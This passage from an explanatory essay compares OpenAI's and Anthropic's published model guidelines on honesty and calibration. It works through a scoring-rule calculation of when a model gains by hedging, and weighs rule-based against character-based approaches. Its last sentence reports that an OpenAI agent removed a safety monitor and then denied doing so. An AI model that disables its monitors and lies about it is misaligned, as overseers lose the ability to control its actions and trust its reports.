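| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −5 |

The even and uneven scores both respect OpenAI's ranking, but they favor different behavior. If *p* is the chance of being right, a confident answer averages 4p − 2 on the even scores and a hedged one averages 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer confidently above 50% and stay silent below it, so it never gains by hedging. On the uneven scores, the averages are 7p − 5 and 2.5p − 1, so the model should stay silent below 40%, hedge between 40% and about 89%, and answer confidently only above that.

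Anthropic's corresponding document, the constitution it published in January 2026, holds its model, Claude, to a higher standard of honesty than many people hold themselves to. It rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike, partly because people need to be able to trust what increasingly influential AI systems tell them. These rules apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play or a persuasive essay a user has requested. The constitution also asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

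This combination is closest to the justified-belief norm plus the demand for faithful uncertainty. A model that sincerely repeated a well-supported mistake would satisfy it but break the knowledge norm. The constitution is stricter than ordinary morality about lying, while Jülich's rule is stricter about evidence, so Claude could satisfy the constitution with a sincere, well-founded claim about the secretary that Jülich's rule would forbid for lack of an adequate certificate.

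Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, because an evaluator can check whether a particular answer complied with them. Guo and Wolfe describe OpenAI's published suite of such tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Character may be more helpful in cases that nobody anticipated, but it is harder to judge from a single answer.

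Neither document guarantees that models will behave as described. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A week earlier, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.
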